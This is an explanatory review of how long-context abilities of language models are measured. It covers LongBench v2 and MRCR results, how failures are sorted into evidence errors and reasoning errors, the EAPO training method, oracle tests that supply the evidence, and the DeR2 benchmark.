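In September 2026, Pham and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 LongBench v2 questions with texts of 90,000 to 128,000 tokens, which the model could read in full. It answered 62% correctly when it read the text directly and between 60% and 68% in four harnesses.

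With 50 questions, the 95% interval around 62% runs from 48% to 74%, so this result cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro was in 2025. The harnesses' scores differed by at most four questions. Their costs differed more. The model cost $0.53 per question when it read the text directly and $0.19 in mini-swe-agent, which stores the text in files and lets the model work on them with commands. mini-swe-agent also tied for the best score. On OOLONG-Synth, which requires a model to combine information from many records, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64% to 86%. The narrow range on LongBench v2 may mean that a harness can help less with its questions.

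The 38% of answers marked wrong cannot all be model errors. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, as the developers estimated, up to 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on these questions could be correct answers marked wrong. If nearly 10% of the keys are wrong, the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval, that share would rise to about a quarter. The rest would still be real failures on a two-year-old benchmark.

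Progress has been easier to see on artificial tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, on the version of MRCR with eight identical requests, the model scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The task is now close to solved for conversations of up to a million tokens.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the technical summary of one of the company's faster models, reports that the model averaged 91.8% on Google's own version of MRCR at 128,000 tokens but 54.0% at 1 million. Its score at 128,000 tokens would have been a poor guide to its score at 1 million. The two other models with a score at 1 million got about 26%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the next model reached 97.0% at 128,000 tokens.

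The website Agentpedia quotes GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5. In the task of listing all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node, Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

In another GraphWalks task, called "parents", the model only has to list the nodes that link directly to a given node. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at 1 million tokens, 18 points higher than on the multi-step task. A model can find every parent by looking for one name, whereas each step of the other task determines which names to look for next. Both tasks used the same input length, so the gap must come from the extra work.

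OpenAI and Google have both introduced newer models since these results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) announced successors to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon.

### What developers report instead

On 10 May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the official reports, model cards and announcements for four new Chinese flagship models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. They looked in the main results tables for seven families of long-context benchmarks, including needle tests, RULER, HELMET and both versions of LongBench, and found none for any of the models.

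Four results appeared elsewhere. One was the LongBench v2 score for DeepSeek's base model. The other three were GLM-5.1's scores on RULER, HELMET and a needle test. Those three came from a small 9-billion-parameter stand-in that Zhipu had used to compare design choices, not from the product that customers use.

The main tables included tests of coding and of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven of these benchmarks for four developers and found scores for 20 of the 28 possible entries. All four developers reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model fixes problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it works with text commands on a computer. Three reported scores on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. All four also reported scores on two tests of difficult academic questions, GPQA-Diamond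 and Humanity's Last Exam.

The audit covered only Chinese developers and did not track MRCR or GraphWalks, so it does not show that the industry has stopped measuring long context. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra still has a long-context section, with two MRCR rows and no scores for competitors' models. The established benchmarks may have become too easy to advertise with, as the needle test has, but this can't be the whole reason, since LongBench v2 still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers may prefer tests that resemble what their customers pay for.

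Agent benchmarks also have some bearing on long context, since work on a large piece of software involves a lot of text. But an agent chooses which files to open and which parts to read, and its harness may shorten or discard older material. When the agent fails, the final score doesn't show whether it never opened the right file, overlooked a line in it, or understood the line and wrote faulty code.

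## How are failures sorted into evidence errors and reasoning errors?

A wrong choice on a multiple-choice LongBench v2 question doesn't show why the model failed, so error analyses sort failures by whether the model had the evidence. A wrong answer is an evidence error if the model missed some or all of the evidence, and a reasoning error if it had the right evidence.

Suppose the context is a 400-page file on a rented office, and the question asks for the last day on which the tenant can give notice to renew the lease. Clause 4 ends the lease on 31 December 2027, and clause 19 requires notice at least six months before the end. An amendment 200 pages later changes the six months to nine, so the correct answer is 31 March 2027. Three models might get it wrong in these ways:

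| Passages the model quotes | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A clause on rent reviews with a deadline of 31 October | 31 October 2027 | Evidence error (all evidence missed) |
| Clauses 4 and 19, without the amendment | 30 June 2027 | Evidence error (evidence partly found) |
| Clauses 4 and 19 and the amendment | 30 April 2027 | Reasoning error (months miscounted) |

The answer of 30 June follows from the two clauses the model quoted, so a labeller who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong. To recognise the evidence error, the labeller would need to know that the amendment exists.

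A fourth model might overlook the amendment and also miscount the months, ending up at 31 July. A tally usually allows only one label per answer. For *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, three experts assigned each error by majority vote to the first stage that failed. By that rule, 31 July is an evidence error and the miscounting is not recorded, so the number of reasoning errors is only the minimum number of times the reasoning failed.

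The labels also show the stage at which a failure occurred, not its cause, as *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) points out. In one of the paper's runs, 14 of the 27 reasoning errors came from questions that required reasoning about time, and none came from questions about a simple fact from a single conversation.

### Making the evidence visible

To apply these definitions, a labeller has to know which passages the model found, and a bare answer doesn't reveal them. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, used an output format that does. Their prompt asks the model for four parts in a fixed order:

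1. an analysis of the question, which sets out what information the model needs and how it will look for it
2. the evidence, as word-for-word quotes from the context
3. the reasoning, which connects the quotes to the answer step by step
4. the answer, which may rest only on the quoted evidence

In the lease example, a labeller who sees that the amendment is missing from the quotes could classify the answer as an evidence error. If the quotes include all three passages, the mistake must come later, in the reasoning. The method has limits, because a model may use a passage without quoting it, and its written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer.

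Guan and colleagues also used the format for training, in a method called evidence-augmented policy optimization (EAPO). In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question and is trained to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so lucky guesses are rewarded too. EAPO adds a reward for good evidence.

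For each question, the model writes six responses. A separate reward model compares the six sets of quotes and scores each from 1 to 5. The score depends on whether the quotes are relevant and free of padding, whether they cover the whole question, how specific they are and whether they contradict each other. In the main version, this evidence score has a weight of 0.3 and the correctness of the answer has a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.1 presumably goes to following the format.

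Because the scores are comparative, an incomplete set of quotes can score well if the other five sets are worse. The scores are good enough for training, which only requires knowing which responses are better, but labelling errors would require knowing whether the evidence was complete.

The reward model also makes mistakes. Guan and colleagues tested it on questions with known evidence. They defined the best of the six sets as the one with the highest ROUGE-L recall, meaning that it reproduced the most of that evidence. The reward model picked the best set 69% of the time at first and 74% after 60 steps of further training. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning*, argue more broadly that rewards for extracted evidence give little feedback on how a model's intermediate steps change the evidence it has.

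EAPO training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, by 5.1 points to 63.1% over eight benchmarks. Training on outcomes alone added 1.2 points. When Guan and colleagues raised the weight of the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.5, the average fell to 59.2%, about the same as with no evidence reward.

### The error counts on LongBench v2

Guan and colleagues then compared the errors of two versions of this model on LongBench v2. They counted failed or partial retrieval as an evidence error, and flawed logic despite correct evidence as a reasoning error. Both kinds were less common after EAPO training.

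| | Training on outcomes only | EAPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence errors | 17.7% | 13.5% | −4.2 |
| Reasoning errors | 20.7% | 15.4% | −5.3 |
| Both together | 38.4% | 28.9% | −9.5 |

The error analysis leaves out who or what assigned the labels, how often two labellers agreed, which label an answer with both faults received, and what total the percentages are based on.

The most natural reading is that they are shares of all the questions. On that reading, the drop in reasoning errors is larger than it looks, because the EAPO model had good evidence more often and so had more opportunities to reason badly. The rate of reasoning errors among the cases with good evidence is

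reasoning errors / (1 − evidence errors)

This gives 20.7/82.3, or about 25%, for the baseline and 15.4/86.5, or about 18%, for EAPO. Guan and colleagues do not report these rates. The calculation assumes that the model had good evidence in every case without an evidence error, but some correct answers will be guesses made without it. If a model without the evidence guesses correctly a quarter of the time, the evidence was missing in 23.6% of the baseline's cases and 18.0% of EAPO's. The rates become 27% and 19%, so guessing alone does not change them much.

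The percentages could also be shares of the wrong answers. In that case, the two categories would cover only 38% of the baseline's failures and 29% of EAPO's, and most failures would be of some other kind.

The number of questions is uncertain too. Guan and colleagues used three of the benchmark's categories: single documents, multiple documents and structured data. Bai and colleagues' full benchmark has 333 questions in these categories, but no whole number of questions out of 333 rounds to 15.4%, because 51 questions are 15.3% and 52 are 15.6%. No whole number out of the full set of 503 rounds to 15.4% either. Either the analysis covered a smaller set or the percentages average several attempts per question. A smaller set is plausible because the experiments limited inputs to 120,000 tokens, which would exclude many of the longest texts.

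A rough calculation from the accuracy scores on the three categories suggests that there were about 280 questions and that accuracy rose about 4 points over the baseline. That gain is hard to reconcile with the error counts. Each answer is correct, an evidence error, a reasoning error or some other error, so the four shares add up to 100%. If evidence and reasoning errors together fell by 9.5 points and accuracy rose by only 4, other errors must have grown by about 5.5 points, or roughly 15 questions.

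Guan and colleagues call evidence and reasoning errors the two "highlighted" categories, so there may be others. One possible category is responses that never reach an answer. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that, on one of RULER's word-counting tasks, copied the list into its reasoning until it reached its limit of about 16,000 tokens, and then stopped without answering. Guan and colleagues set a limit of 8,000 tokens and asked for evidence quotes "as comprehensive as possible", so some responses in their study may also have reached the limit before answering. Other possible categories are answers in the wrong format and misunderstandings of the question.

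Other errors would grow by about as much as reasoning errors fall, 5.5 points against 5.3. Most of the avoided reasoning errors may have become failures with a different label, and the gain in accuracy may have come from finding more evidence. The estimates are too rough to establish this, but a complete table of categories would settle it.

Chance may also explain part of the change. With 280 questions, evidence errors would fall from about 50 to 38 and reasoning errors from about 58 to 43. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the falls with their 95% margins would be 4.2 ± 6.0 points for evidence errors and 5.3 ± 6.4 points for reasoning errors. Only the combined fall, 9.5 ± 7.8 points, would be clearly different from zero. Both models answered the same questions, so the true margins may be narrower, but calculating them requires the results for each question.

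### Did better evidence improve the reasoning?

Guan and colleagues interpret the fall in both evidence errors and reasoning errors as a "cascading positive effect" in which the EAPO model finds better evidence and therefore makes fewer mistakes in the reasoning that follows. This is plausible, since someone who has the exact wording of a lease amendment is less likely to misapply it than someone who has half a sentence of it.

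The EAPO model made reasoning errors on 15.4% of all questions, compared with 20.7% for the baseline. It also found good evidence more often. If it had still made reasoning errors in 25% of the cases with good evidence, as the baseline did, its share would have risen to 21.8% of all questions. So if the labels are reliable, something besides the amount of evidence found also changed.

Part of the fall may have occurred because the additional questions were easy. A model that finds the evidence for a few more simple questions will have a lower rate of reasoning errors even if it reasons no better. But this effect is too small to explain the whole fall. If all the evidence errors that EAPO avoided had become correct answers and nothing else had changed, the rate would be 20.7/86.5, or 24%, well above the 18% that the reported figures imply. The effect could be larger only if the EAPO model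 stopped finding the evidence for some difficult questions while finding it for a greater number of easy ones. The totals aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

The training may also have improved the reasoning directly. When a model's six responses to a question are all correct or all incorrect, a reward based on outcomes alone scores them the same, and the model learns little. The evidence score still separates the better responses from the worse ones. The model trained with EAPO may therefore have learned more from the same questions, and responses with better evidence may also be better reasoned. Both error rates would then fall without one drop causing the other.

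Fang and colleagues' experiments show that rewarding evidence does not improve answers in general. They trained three models with a reward that counts how much of the reasoning overlaps with each part of the context:

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with the evidence − 0.3 × overlap with the distractors

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the relevant part of the text. With the full formula, the models' average scores were 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than after training on accuracy alone. Without the penalty for distractors, they were 1.7 to 8.3 points *lower*. The models had learned to copy more of everything, and on RULER one model's reasoning doubled in length.

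LongBench v2 was a partial exception, since the reward for evidence raised scores there in four of six comparisons even without the penalty. Guan and colleagues' reward model also marks down irrelevant quotes, so EAPO is closer to the full formula than to the version that failed. The experiments suggest that a well-designed evidence reward leads to more correct answers. However, Fang and colleagues did not sort the remaining errors, so it is unclear whether the gain came from finding the evidence or from using it.

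A more direct test would be to give both of Guan and colleagues' models the same evidence and compare their answers. If the EAPO model still made fewer mistakes, the training would have improved its reasoning directly. If the difference disappeared, better evidence would be the likelier explanation. Guan and colleagues did run an experiment with supplied evidence, but they used it to find out whether evidence or reasoning limits performance.

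### What an error analysis has to state

Another group could repeat Guan and colleagues' training without being able to repeat their error analysis. To repeat the analysis, the group would need to know which questions it covers, how many attempts the model had at each, and how many answers fall into each category, including correct answers and failures outside the two main groups. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for models that handle text and images, sorts all wrong answers to attempted questions by whether the model had located the evidence. One of its more detailed labels is for output that never ends.

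The analysis must also state which items it excludes. For *LazyMem*, the experts excluded questions with faulty reference answers and answers that the automatic judge had misgraded. Faulty answer keys can especially inflate the count of reasoning errors, because a model that finds and understands the right passage can still appear to have reasoned badly. At the estimated error rate of 3%, about 8 of 280 LongBench v2 questions would have faulty keys, which could account for almost a fifth of EAPO's roughly 43 reasoning errors.

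Labellers need a list of the passages that count as evidence. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of very long documents, records the supporting pages for each question and rules that a correct answer must satisfy. Its developers explain that without these records, it is hard to tell whether a system missed the right page, used the wrong one or ignored a condition in the question. Since Bai and colleagues did not release the annotators' evidence for LongBench v2, anyone who labels errors on it should publish their own evidence list with the results.

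Compiling the list also requires judgment. For the question on the image-generation repository, a labeller has to decide whether quoting the set-up instructions is enough or whether the model must also quote the code that rules out the other options.

Partial matches need explicit rules as well, and existing studies have chosen different ones:

- *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, has a category for minor retrieval misses, in which the system returns material from the right group of tasks but not the exact record with the answer. If the exact record is there and the answer is still wrong, the failure is a reading error. The developers add that the memory system often shares the blame for reading errors, because it chooses how to present the evidence.
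- *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long documents with images, counts surplus pages as an error in finding evidence, along with missing ones. By this rule, a model that quoted all three lease passages and an irrelevant page on parking would have made an evidence error.
- *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) counts it as a reasoning failure when a model has access to the right text but fails to extract the information. In the lease example, where the whole file is in the context, overlooking the amendment could fall under this heading.
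- *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many steps, has a separate category for errors that result from an earlier wrong step.

None of these rules is wrong, but each changes which category some answers fall into, so a comparison between two models is meaningful only if the labellers applied the same rules to both.

Finally, readers need to know who assigned the labels and how reliable they are. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two labellers for the agreement they would reach by chance:

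κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) had two people sort 300 failures into six types. The two agreed on 71% of the failures. With chance agreement of about 30%, this gives a kappa of 0.588, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Automatic labels agreed less well with the final human labels, with a kappa of 0.355.

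People can label errors more consistently with clear categories and some training. For *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of models' answers on Vietnamese law, two law students independently labelled each of 480 outputs using a list of nine error types. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72, and a group discussion settled the disagreements. For *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI models labelled agents' failures. Their kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 depending on the task, even though the comparison covered only failures that both had found. Human experts resolved the conflicts.

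Labelling every error by hand is not always practical. In *LongDS-Bench*, a model labelled 3,207 wrong steps, and people checked samples of its work. This is a reasonable compromise if the developers report agreement between the model and the human checkers for each category, since overall agreement can be high even when agreement on separating evidence errors from reasoning errors is poor.

Even slightly inconsistent labelling could change the result on LongBench v2. If the test had about 280 questions, there were 12 fewer evidence errors, and a labeller could produce that difference by judging 12 borderline cases more generously for one model than for the other. Labellers should therefore not know which model wrote an answer. Publishing the label for each question would let others check the borderline cases and see whether the reasoning errors that EAPO avoided became correct answers or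 moved into another category.

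## What happens when the model is handed the evidence?

An oracle test separates retrieval failures from reasoning failures without using somebody's judgment of what the model found, which error labels depend on. Testers ask the model the same questions twice, first with the full context and then with only the evidence. They attribute the failures that disappear in the second run to retrieval and those that remain to reasoning.

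Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the full context and 75 with the evidence alone. Of its 40 original failures, 15 have disappeared. In general, with scores in percent,

share of failures removed = (oracle score − full-context score) / (100 − full-context score)

This attributes 15/40, or 37.5%, of the errors to retrieval and the remaining 62.5% to reasoning. Both are net figures. For example, the model may have corrected 20 answers and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones, which only the results for each question would show.

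The formula also ignores what the model could answer without any text. Xia therefore adds a no-context test and calculates how much of the benefit of the evidence survives when the model has to find it in the full context:

recovered share = (full-context score − no-context score) / (oracle score − no-context score)

Xia ran these tests on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require linking facts from different Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-14B had an average F1 score of 24.1 with no text, 73.3 with the full context and 76.7 with the evidence alone. With the full context, it therefore recovered 49.2 of the 52.6 points it gained with the evidence alone, or 94%. On artificial texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its scores were 0, 53.8 and 90.3, so it recovered 60%.

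This measure is meaningless where the evidence does not help. Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and in 9 of them Qwen2.5-14B did at least as well with no text as with the evidence. A model can also score higher than its oracle score, which is its score with the annotated evidence alone. On the artificial texts, Qwen2.5-14B did so with passages that a search program had selected, scoring 97.5. Annotated evidence can lack a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that makes a passage easier to understand.

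### The MuSiQue experiment

Guan and colleagues used an oracle test to justify rewarding evidence in their training method, EAPO. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is related to the model in their error analysis, on MuSiQue, a dataset in the first LongBench. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages. The model scored 45.0% with the full context and 63.0% when given the evidence, and they concluded that extracting evidence is the "decisive bottleneck" in long-context reasoning.

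The model had failed on 55% of the questions, so the gain of 18 points from supplying the evidence, though large, removed only about a third of the failures (18/55). On the usual reading of an oracle test, that third would be retrieval failures and the rest reasoning failures, so reasoning would account for about twice as many failures as retrieval.

That reading may also be wrong, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted the supplied evidence after seeing both the question and the correct answer. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example question "When did the manager who recruited David Beckham manage Manchester United?" A model with the full context answered with the dates of Matt Busby, an earlier manager. An extractor that knows the answer is "from 1986 to 2013" would pick out the sentence with Alex Ferguson's dates and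 leave Busby out. The model being tested could then answer correctly by copying the only dates it sees, without working out who recruited Beckham.

The extraction could also have lowered the score. If Gemini left out a passage that the smaller model needed, the failure would look like a reasoning error. The oracle score mixes these two effects, and people would have to check the extracted passages to separate them.

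Guan and colleagues base another argument on an experiment in which the model wrote several alternatives and a judge picked the best. The model first drew up three sets of evidence for each question. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when a program chose among them by similarity to the question, by 9 points when a language model chose, and by 11 with a stronger judge. But accuracy did not improve when the judge compared only the reasoning that followed the evidence, and judging both was slightly worse than judging the evidence alone.

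Their explanation is that the reasoning hardly varied once the evidence was fixed. For 96.5% of the questions, the alternatives had the same core logic and conclusion, so the judge had almost nothing to choose between. When the evidence varied, this figure fell to 76%.

The explanation is convincing, but it weakens the argument. If a model makes the same mistake three times, a judge has no better version to pick. The experiment shows that sampling more of this model's reasoning is useless, but not whether the reasoning is right.

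Other results in the same paper suggest that a different way of reasoning could help. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model of the same size trained to reason at length before answering, scored 60.0% on MuSiQue without supplied evidence, 15 points above the Instruct model and nearly as large a gain as the evidence brought. After EAPO training it reached 65.0%, above the supposed ceiling of 63.0%. Longer reasoning may help a model find evidence as well as use it, so these scores don't establish which was the bottleneck, but they do show that an oracle score applies only to the model that produced it. *Chain-of-Memory* reports a similar result on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.2% with the full histories, which averaged 105,000 tokens, and beat two smaller models that received only the evidence.

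The training results support Guan and colleagues' conclusion better than the oracle test does. Training on outcomes alone raised the Instruct model's MuSiQue score from 45.0% to 51.5%, while EAPO raised it to 59.5%. The training data included lengthened MuSiQue questions, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Repeating the facts after the text

On MuSiQue, the model was given a short text containing the evidence instead of the long text. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues used an artificial benchmark called Deduction, where they supplied the evidence without removing any of the original text.

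A program picks one of six topics, such as people's ages, fruit prices or the temperatures of planets, and assigns random numbers to invented items. It then hides statements about these items in long filler text. One statement might give Nancy's age as 92, and another might describe Quinn as 77 years younger than Nancy. The question is how old Quinn is, and the answer is 15. Statements about six other people serve as distractors. The question names Quinn, so the statement about Quinn is easy to find, but nothing in the question points to Nancy.

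Without filler, all three models tested scored at least 95%, so they could do the arithmetic. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70%, Qwen2.5 3B scored 28% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 14%.

The models' written reasoning shows where they went wrong. They recalled the statement that the question points to in 80–90% of cases at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but recalled the other statement much less often as the text grew. (One passage of the paper swaps the two statements, but the paper's worked example fits this reading.) Telling a model to retrieve useful information before reasoning made the omissions worse. A likely reason is that Nancy's age does not look useful until the model has read that Quinn's age depends on it. Any output format that asks for all the evidence before the reasoning, as EAPO's does, may have the same weakness.

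Zhang and colleagues then made retrieval easier in two ways. Asking directly for the fact that models tended to miss ("What is Nancy's age?") improved success by 35%. Repeating the necessary facts after the long text brought performance back to 85% of its level without filler. A model that scores 95% without filler would then score about 81%.

A shorter input might explain the gain in the MuSiQue test, but it cannot explain the gain in the second result, where the filler and distractors were still present. Repeating the facts did move them next to the question, though, which may help in itself.

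The missing 15% doesn't fit either error category well. The facts appeared immediately before the question, and the model could do the arithmetic when there was no filler. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the long text spreads the model's attention too thinly. A simple oracle calculation would count these failures as reasoning errors, although they would disappear if the text were short.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This is well supported for Deduction, but the benchmark's reasoning consists of one subtraction, so it could hardly have shown reasoning to be the bottleneck. The models are also small and now old. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* and also made the short version of the task almost trivial. They hid pairs of facts among unrelated ones and asked questions that required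 both. At 10,000 characters, every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials, so the researchers could attribute failures in longer texts to the length or to the sparser evidence.

On harder questions, the share of failures that disappear in an oracle test can vary a lot, even within one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue. It scored 45% at 16,000 tokens, the same as Guan and colleagues' model, but 78% in a version without filler. Removing the filler eliminated 60% of its failures (33 of 55 percentage points), compared with a third in Guan and colleagues' test. The two studies differ in the model, the length of the texts and the form of the evidence, any of which could explain the gap.

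### DeR2: four versions of each question

An oracle test can also have several steps, each removing a different difficulty. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a paper from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, does this with its DeR2 benchmark. The questions come from theoretical research papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students earned 2,500 yuan for each question they wrote, 25 times the basic fee for a LongBench v2 question.

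For each question, the annotator listed the concepts needed to solve it, meaning the relevant theorems, formulas and other general results. The annotator then collected documents that explain these concepts and others that are on the same topic but don't help. None of the documents contains the answer. A question comes with 6.5 documents on average, and models answer it in four settings:

- Question only: the model has to rely on what it knows.
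- Full set: the model receives the relevant documents and the distractors.
- Relevant documents: the model receives the same documents without the distractors.
- Concepts: the model receives the list of concepts and no documents.

The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models and the results for four of them.

| | Question only | Full set | Relevant documents | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
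| Average of 14 models | 55.9% | 51.2% | 62.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |

With the full set of documents, models failed on 48.8% of the questions on average. Removing the distractors lowered the failure rate by 11.7 points, and the paper attributes those failures to trouble picking out the right evidence. Replacing the documents with a list of concepts lowered it by another 12.5 points, which reflects failures to extract the concepts from relevant text. Models still failed on 24.6% of the questions when they had every concept they needed. Roughly a quarter of the failures thus came from distractors, a quarter from extraction and half from using the concepts.

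The models differ in ways that aren't visible in the averages. GPT-5.2 lost 12.4 points to extraction and only 0.3 to distractors. Gemini 3 Pro lost about as much to extraction, but another 14.6 points to distractors. Comparing only the full set with the concepts would have shown that Gemini 3 Pro lost more, but not that distractors caused nearly all of the difference.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. The paper's explanation is that documents can make a model abandon a workable line of reasoning based on its own knowledge without building a new one from the text. If so, some failures with the full set don't come from missing evidence or being unable to reason about the problem, since the model could solve it without the documents.

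The losses are less precise than the table suggests, partly because the software cut long inputs to 30,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end. It did this because some models could not handle all the documents. Research papers are often longer than that limit. If it applied to all the documents together, many of the relevant passages never reached the models, and adding distractors would have pushed out even more. Part of the loss that the paper attributes to distractors and extraction would then come from the truncation.

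The selection of questions also affects the results. Annotators tested each question on a model such as DeepSeek-R1. The model had to fail all three attempts without the concepts, then succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts with them. If it succeeded every time with the concepts, the annotator usually had to make the question harder. The benchmark's questions are therefore hard to reason about even with the right concepts, which partly explains why many reasoning failures remain. The rule was less successful at excluding questions that models can answer from memory, as the 14 models averaged 55.9% without any documents.

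Models do not always use the material they receive. A language model compared the concepts in five of the models' written reasoning with the annotators' lists. When the models received the list, they used about 69% of the required concepts. With documents they used 28%, the same share as without documents. Some failures in the concepts setting are therefore omissions of supplied material rather than faulty steps in an argument. The comparison is rough because a model may use a theorem without naming it.

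### What else the supplied evidence changes

Handing the model the evidence usually changes several things at once, so the gain in an oracle test may not all come from retrieval, as the test assumes. The input also becomes shorter, which may itself help. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports lower accuracy on longer inputs even when the model could attend only to the evidence and the question.

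Giving a model only the evidence also removes the distractors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) isolates this effect by removing only irrelevant text. On BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in long books, cutting the context to a quarter of its length this way raised Claude Haiku's score from 19.6% to 27.9%. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in long-context retrieval to passages that compete with the evidence, so removing those passages may matter more than shortening the text.

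Whoever selects the evidence also does some of the reasoning. In DeR2, the list of concepts shows the model which theorems to apply, and choosing a method is often the hardest part of a theoretical problem. Similarly, a tester who supplies only the passages that support the correct option in a multiple-choice question nearly reveals the answer, so a fair test would also supply the passages that bear on the other options.

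The result depends on how narrowly the tester selects the evidence. *DocScope* gave models the relevant pages of long illustrated documents, then added the locations of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally added the facts from those regions as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 70% with the full document, 4.1 points more with the relevant pages, and 92% with the facts. Retrieval therefore accounts for about a seventh of its failures if the pages count as the evidence, but nearly three quarters if the facts do. The regions made little difference, so most of the gain came from the model no longer having to read tables, charts and text correctly.

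Having to find the right pages lowers recent models' scores less than it lowered older models' scores. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about real PDF documents. The table shows three of these models and the share of their failures that went away when they were given the evidence, calculated from their scores.

| | All pages | Relevant pages only | Failures removed |
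|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 74.0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.4% | 80.2% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.1% | 81.7% | 12% |

These shares probably understate the difficulty of finding evidence in a long document. A third of the benchmark's questions are about charts on single pages, which require no searching. The models also read documents longer than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so the test doesn't show how well they handle a whole document at once.

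The newest models still failed on most of the same questions when given the right pages, but Sourati and colleagues found that many of these were failures to read the page. Adding human transcriptions of the tables raised accuracy on table questions by another 13 to 14 points. In an oracle test with page images, all of those reading failures would have counted as reasoning errors.

Testers can also rerun only the questions that a model got wrong. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of memory systems, does this for questions that the system answered wrongly even though a search could reach the right past conversation. It supplies the evidence again and checks whether the answer improves. This focuses on the failures that need explaining, but some answers may improve on a second attempt anyway. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in six out of ten attempts has a 60% chance of succeeding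 after a failure, even with the same context. Testers should therefore also rerun the failed questions with the original context and attribute only the improvement beyond that to the evidence.

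## Why do studies disagree about which error is more common?

The share of failures that researchers attribute to reasoning varies, even between studies of the same dataset. On LongMemEval, it is 13% in one study and 87% in another.

*Chain-of-Memory*, *LazyMem* and *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, whose system is called MERA, study memory systems, in which software searches past conversations and a language model answers from the passages the search returns. All three used LongMemEval, the set of questions about long chat histories, and LoCoMo, which has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. In *LongDS-Bench*, an agent analyses data over about 33 consecutive requests. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave models programming problems and had them work through the algorithm step by step instead of writing code.

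| Study | Task | Answering model | Failures | Labelling rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chain-of-Memory* | LongMemEval | Qwen3-32B | 118 | Search failed, or model misused what it received | 74.6% reasoning, 25.4% evidence |
| MERA | LongMemEval | Qwen3-30B or GPT-4o-mini | 31 | Automatic checks and a model's judgment | 87.1% reasoning, 3.2% evidence |
| MERA | LoCoMo | Qwen3-30B or GPT-4o-mini | 655 | Same | 63.5% reasoning, 27.2% evidence |
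| *LazyMem* | LongMemEval | Qwen3-32B | 15 | Three experts, first stage that failed | 0 search, 13 compression, 2 reasoning |
| *LazyMem* | LoCoMo | Qwen3-32B | 60 | Same | 24 search, 12 compression, 24 reasoning |
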